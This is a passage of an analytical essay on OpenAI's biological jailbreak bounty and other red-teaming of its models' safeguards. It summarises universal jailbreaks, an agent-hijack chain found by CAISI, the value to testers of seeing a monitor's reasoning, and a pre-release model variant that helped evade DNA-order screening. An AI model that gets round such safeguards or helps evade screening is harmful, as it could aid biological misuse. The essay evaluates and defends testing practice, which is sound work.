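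OpenAI is right to forbid participants from publishing working prompts and hazardous answers, and probably detailed descriptions of their methods. But the NDA as reported would also cover a finding such as "I spent 60 hours on this and got nowhere," which is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

### Could OpenAI safely publish totals?

In March 2026, by comparison, Quinn could report the number of rewards and the average payment for both of OpenAI's public bounties, even though the Safety Bug Bounty had opened only days earlier. These figures give a rough idea of how active the programs are without revealing how to attack anything.

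A biological jailbreak is more dangerous than most flaws those programs cover, but SecureBio has shown that testers can discuss biological safeguards publicly too. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. On 2 December SecureBio published a summary of the weakness it had found in the model's refusals and OpenAI's fix. It was able to show the public that OpenAI had responded within about a week, without publishing a dangerous prompt.

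Even totals could arguably help attackers. If OpenAI announced that three people had found universal jailbreaks, an attacker would know that the search was worth attempting. If it also published how long they had taken, the attacker would know roughly how much work to expect.

This argument is weaker because OpenAI has already published the same kind of information, including how quickly UK AISI could find universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. OpenAI added in that model's system card that UK AISI expected to find similar ones again. If OpenAI can publish that about a continuing weakness, it can surely publish the number of biological jailbreaks it has already repaired. If timing is a concern, it could wait until each repair is finished.

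Totals could also mislead. A company could boast that nobody had won its prize without mentioning that only four people had tried. That is a reason to publish more figures. Suppose the bookseller wrote this after his contest: "Forty readers spent about 600 hours trying. One text revealed all ten endings. I paid the reader who found it, changed the filter nine days later, and checked that her text no longer works." A customer could judge from this how hard the chatbot was to beat without learning the winning text or any novel's ending.

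OpenAI could publish a similar paragraph for each round. It should include the number of people who made an attempt, their total hours, and any wins, payments and fixes. It should also name the exact version of the model. When OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, it kept the July version in Codex, so a prompt could jailbreak one version but not the other.

Even if OpenAI published totals, outsiders would still have to take its word that a repair worked. It could ask an independent group to rerun the winning prompts in private and publish only whether they still worked. OpenAI has already shown its unpublished biological threat scenarios to selected outside experts and given UK AISI extensive access to its biological safeguards, including unreleased prototypes, so sharing a few winning prompts would add little to what it has already disclosed privately.

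OpenAI has an especially strong reason to publish the results of the first round, because it cited that bounty to justify releasing ChatGPT agent. More than a year later, it should be able to say whether the bounty helped it find any jailbreaks.

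## What has other testing found about the same safeguards?

Testers outside the bounty have found weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards several times since 2025, and OpenAI has usually reported a fix. The safeguards have probably become harder to beat, with some setbacks. Most of these testers could see things an attacker couldn't, such as why a monitor had blocked an answer. This makes them better placed than bounty entrants to find weaknesses, but they can't show directly how long an outsider would need to find the same ones.

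### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 110 attempts to attack it. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat, which also reported that red teams had exposed seven universal exploits. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to write fixes before the launch.

About one attempt in seven was therefore serious, but that isn't an attacker's chance of success. The testers were experts who could learn from each failure, and one bad answer provides much less than a working weapon would require. Like most results of this kind, the rate was also measured before the developer fixed what the testers found. It no longer applies after those fixes, and nobody knows how hard the next weakness will be to find.

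UK AISI worked on the safeguards of both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), OpenAI gave the testers access to versions of the model with some guardrails removed, to its internal policy on biological misuse, and to the reasoning that the monitors produced while judging a conversation. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that UK AISI could test others separately, and it disabled the system that bans accounts.

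Seeing the monitor's reasoning is especially valuable to testers. Suppose the bookseller's filter records what gave the murderer away each time it blocks an answer. A tester who can read those records knows what to change, while an ordinary reader has to guess why the answer was blocked. The tester may therefore find a weakness in an afternoon that would take the reader a month.

UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct its policy enforcement, and others to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitors.

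Some of the weaknesses were mistakes in how OpenAI had configured the product, which meant harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. These were much closer to ordinary software bugs than a cleverly worded prompt is, because an engineer can find the unmoderated route and add a check. So OpenAI's 2023 claim that model safety issues aren't discrete bugs doesn't hold for every way around a safeguard.

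According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would probably have attracted attention and eventually lost the account.

This is the best public evidence on how hard it was to find a universal biological jailbreak in 2025, and it is fairly encouraging, though it implies that UK AISI could still find such attacks. Because OpenAI had disabled the bans, the testing didn't show whether they would have come in time. If an attack takes 200 flagged messages to develop, a ban after 20 would probably stop it, but if OpenAI takes a week to review the account, the attacker may already have finished. OpenAI didn't publish the number of flags or how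 long a ban would have taken.

OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns. That is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, though hours alone don't show how good the testers were or what they tried.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its best-known finding was a pair of security flaws, unrelated to biology, that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time.

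OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the security flaws CAISI found, but worked with UK AISI on the biological safeguards for months. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that security flaws and jailbreaks need different treatment, though the configuration mistakes show that the line between them isn't always clear.

The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend across the industry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of malicious request. But the report also notes that safeguards vary a lot between models and that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

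### GPT-5.6: strong results for biology, weak ones for cybersecurity

Four private organizations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI published its system card. OpenAI gave them a version of the API that behaved like the product but also displayed the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. The testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which had to produce prohibited answers on several examples. OpenAI had separate grading criteria for biology and cybersecurity.

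OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated all of the organizations' findings before launch. It didn't say how many jailbreaks there were or whether any concerned biology. After the first check, it tried the jailbreaks on longer tests, but the two it named, CyberGym and ExploitBench, cover cybersecurity.

OpenAI published figures on the monitor's performance in biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of the cases it should have. The rate was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers.

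These numbers suggest that the two checks tend to miss the same cases. Suppose a case counts as caught if either check flags it, and the checks make their mistakes independently. The share that both would miss is:

0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 0.013

That is 1.3%, but the system missed 5.2%, about four times as much. The calculation is rough because OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined the results. Still, the pattern makes sense, because if a request doesn't look dangerous, the answer to it may not either.

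The 94.8% is also an average over examples that OpenAI had collected from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic conversations, whereas a jailbreaker looks for the exceptions. Suppose the bookseller's filter catches 95 of every 100 answers that name a murderer. That score doesn't show whether the five misses have anything in common. Unrelated misses would be of little use to a reader, but if the misses share some feature of the wording, a reader who discovers it may be able to get the ending of every novel in the shop.

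OpenAI ran another test to prepare for models at the Critical level, meaning models that could help experts create new biological threats. Red-teamers attempted six tasks that stood in for parts of that work, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI called this an early result and said it was still adding tasks.

The model's own refusals got slightly worse. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe biological requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But it avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of the harmless requests, up from 91.7%. That is a large improvement for biologists, and probably worth a small loss in one layer of the safeguards if the monitors were as good as OpenAI's figures suggest.

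The 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching are less informative about biology than they sound. OpenAI counts these hours in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip, so one such chip would have taken about 80 years. But OpenAI measured the jailbreaks it found on cybersecurity tasks:

- With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it managed without one.
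- With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak initially worked on 10.0% of the tasks.
- After OpenAI made repairs, it worked on none.

Some jailbreaks are less useful to an attacker because they make the model less capable, but the first figure shows that this one barely reduced the model's capability. The last figure applies only to this jailbreak, and OpenAI gave no matching set of figures for biology.

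UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity in every round of its testing up to launch. OpenAI reported no biological results from those rounds, so the reported results don't show whether the biological safeguards held.

The cyber result is still slightly worrying for biology because OpenAI uses the same monitor design in both areas. However, the monitor seems considerably better at biology. It caught only 80.6% of the difficult cyber examples, so the share it missed was nearly four times as large as in biology.

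The result also shows why OpenAI can't rely on automated searching alone. It spent an enormous amount of computing power looking for universal jailbreaks, and UK AISI's testers, who could see the monitor's reasoning and labels, often developed theirs within hours. (It isn't clear how much of the automated search OpenAI had finished when UK AISI tested each version.)

### GPT-6 Astra: a large improvement with an exaggerated baseline

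In September 2026 OpenAI published a test of how often its models refused a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It ran the models without the surrounding monitors. These are the results for the two biological categories:

| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

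The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% comes from a comparison that is unfair to the older models, because OpenAI had told its attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier versions of GPT. Those versions would naturally do badly on such prompts. The 5.8% therefore does not estimate how often GPT-5.6 refuses dangerous biological requests in ordinary use.

The scores for the GPT-6 models are more meaningful. OpenAI had trained Astra to resist this kind of attack, so Astra could have learned to recognize one attacker's style. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. It also tested the models against attackers that could adapt over several messages and differed considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers too, so the improvement is probably real.

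Even a refusal rate of 97.3% leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each of 50 different attacks had an independent 2.7% chance of working on the bare model, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 0.75

Real attacks aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different. But the example shows why a high refusal rate isn't enough without monitors as a backup. OpenAI's multi-message test accounts for persistent attackers by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attack in the attacker's budget.

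The low scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are also relevant to the bounty, because both models were in scope in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's attacker models could produce plenty of prompts that beat the models on their own. Entrants who used similar methods may have found the refusals easier to get past than the monitors, which they couldn't see. If so, those rounds mainly tested the monitors. This is speculative, because OpenAI's attackers may have been much better than most entrants.

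SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, using its own set of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many got through. But Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%, so it wrongly refused nearly five times as many.

On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, the Astra model without its safeguards responded safely 99.8% of the time. With its safeguards on, it failed to refuse 17.1% of SecureBio's requests. The two groups used different requests and may have disagreed about which ones deserved a refusal. The answers a model gives can also vary a lot in risk, as SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 17.1% could include several dangerous answers or many low-risk ones. The difference between the two results is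 a good reason not to rely on a developer's score alone, since the developer also decides what counts as safe.

The four private organizations found no qualifying jailbreak of Astra, which is a better result than for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI may have counted findings differently. OpenAI explained how it measured a jailbreak's severity for cybersecurity but not for biology, so it is hard to know how demanding the biology tests were.

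OpenAI also reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of its automated search on Astra. This figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacker models, which OpenAI says had become more efficient. The figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

### GPT-6.2: a lost layer

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for reporting the decline plainly and considered the problem partly mitigated.

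SecureBio tested whether an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as an agent, could evade the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. With the biological classifiers switched off, the variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and continued helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still be useful with harmful material.

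OpenAI corrected the variant before the release, and the production safeguards had blocked every request all along. SecureBio gave two reasons why the model's own refusals matter even when the classifiers work. Someone may find a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. If the model doesn't refuse in those cases, nothing else will stop the answer in time.

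OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research program lets vetted organizations get riskier biological answers for legitimate work. OpenAI says it still monitors these organizations and blocks the highest-risk kinds of help. Still, relaxing one safeguard makes the others more important.

SecureBio's account is also valuable because it came directly from the testers. OpenAI provided access and advice on getting the best performance from the models, but SecureBio chose its own methods. For earlier models, OpenAI published most of the results and decided what to include.

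### What can privileged testers show?

A tester with privileged access is more likely to find a weakness. If she can read the monitor's reasoning for a month and still can't find a universal jailbreak, an attacker without that access would probably struggle too. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because an attacker without her access might have needed far longer or given up.

A successful bounty entrant has shown that an outsider can beat the product with little inside information. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the safeguards are strong, because the entrant may simply have lacked time or an understanding of how the monitors work.

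| Method | What the testers can see or change | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's testing in 2025 | Monitor reasoning and internal policies; some safeguards switched off | How the layers fail, and whether repairs make attacks harder | Bans were disabled, so the testers didn't face a real attacker's risk |
| Private red teams | Feedback on what the safeguards blocked and, for GPT-5.6, the monitor's reasoning | Whether experienced attackers can find a serious jailbreak before release | OpenAI sets the criteria and publishes few details |
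| SecureBio's testing | Variants with different safeguards on or off | Which layer refuses a harmful request | Limited to the requests in its tests |
| OpenAI's automated search | The model's reasoning and internal policies | Whether known types of attack still work at a large scale | May miss methods that people would think of |
| Bio bug bounty | The product, with no promised feedback from the monitors | Whether an outsider can find a universal jailbreak | A failure means little without the number of serious attempts |

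SecureBio discovered that the model behind GPT-6.2's classifiers had stopped refusing. The bounty would almost certainly have missed this, because noticing it required switching the classifiers off. An entrant would have seen only a blocked answer and would have had no prize to claim.

Testers with privileged access can also help OpenAI fix the safeguards. A bounty entrant can report only that a prompt worked, but if UK AISI reports that a monitor misread a certain kind of request and includes the monitor's reasoning, OpenAI's engineers know where to start.

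### What does a bounty add?

A bounty could give a realistic estimate of the effort a jailbreak takes, because entrants work from roughly an attacker's position. Testers with privileged access can't measure that effort. UK AISI, for example, could estimate how many flags an attacker would trigger, but couldn't show how an attacker would behave after being blocked fifty times without an explanation.

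Even bounty entrants are imperfect stand-ins for attackers. They have permission, a deadline and a known set of questions, and they probably don't expect OpenAI to ban them for trying. They may also be much better at jailbreaking than the novices OpenAI worries about.

The second benefit is new people. OpenAI has worked with its private red-teaming organizations over many launches and values their knowledge of its policies and safeguards. That experience makes them efficient, but people who have attacked the same system for years may keep trying attacks like those that worked before. An entrant who doesn't know how OpenAI thinks about its safeguards may try something the experienced testers wouldn't.

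Most of the contracted testing takes place before a release, on versions that OpenAI is still changing. UK AISI's configuration findings show that a product can have gaps that a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal. Bounty entrants attack the released product, so they could catch a mistake that OpenAI introduced in its final changes. OpenAI says its contracted testers also continue after release, which reduces this advantage.

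A bounty is a poor replacement for any of the other testing methods because it rewards one kind of attack and can't examine each layer of the safeguards separately. If OpenAI could pay for only one kind of outside testing, it should choose experts with privileged access, because they have found more of the publicly known weaknesses and given OpenAI the information to fix them. But the bounty's prizes are a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours on the same problem.

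OpenAI could learn more by using the two methods together. It could give a contracted team and a group of bounty entrants the same model and the same questions, and record how many hours each group needed. If the contracted team needed 20 hours with the monitor's labels and the entrants needed 400 without them, the safeguards would depend heavily on attackers not knowing how they work, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to guard that information. If both groups needed about 20 hours, hiding the labels would provide very little protection, and OpenAI would need better monitors.
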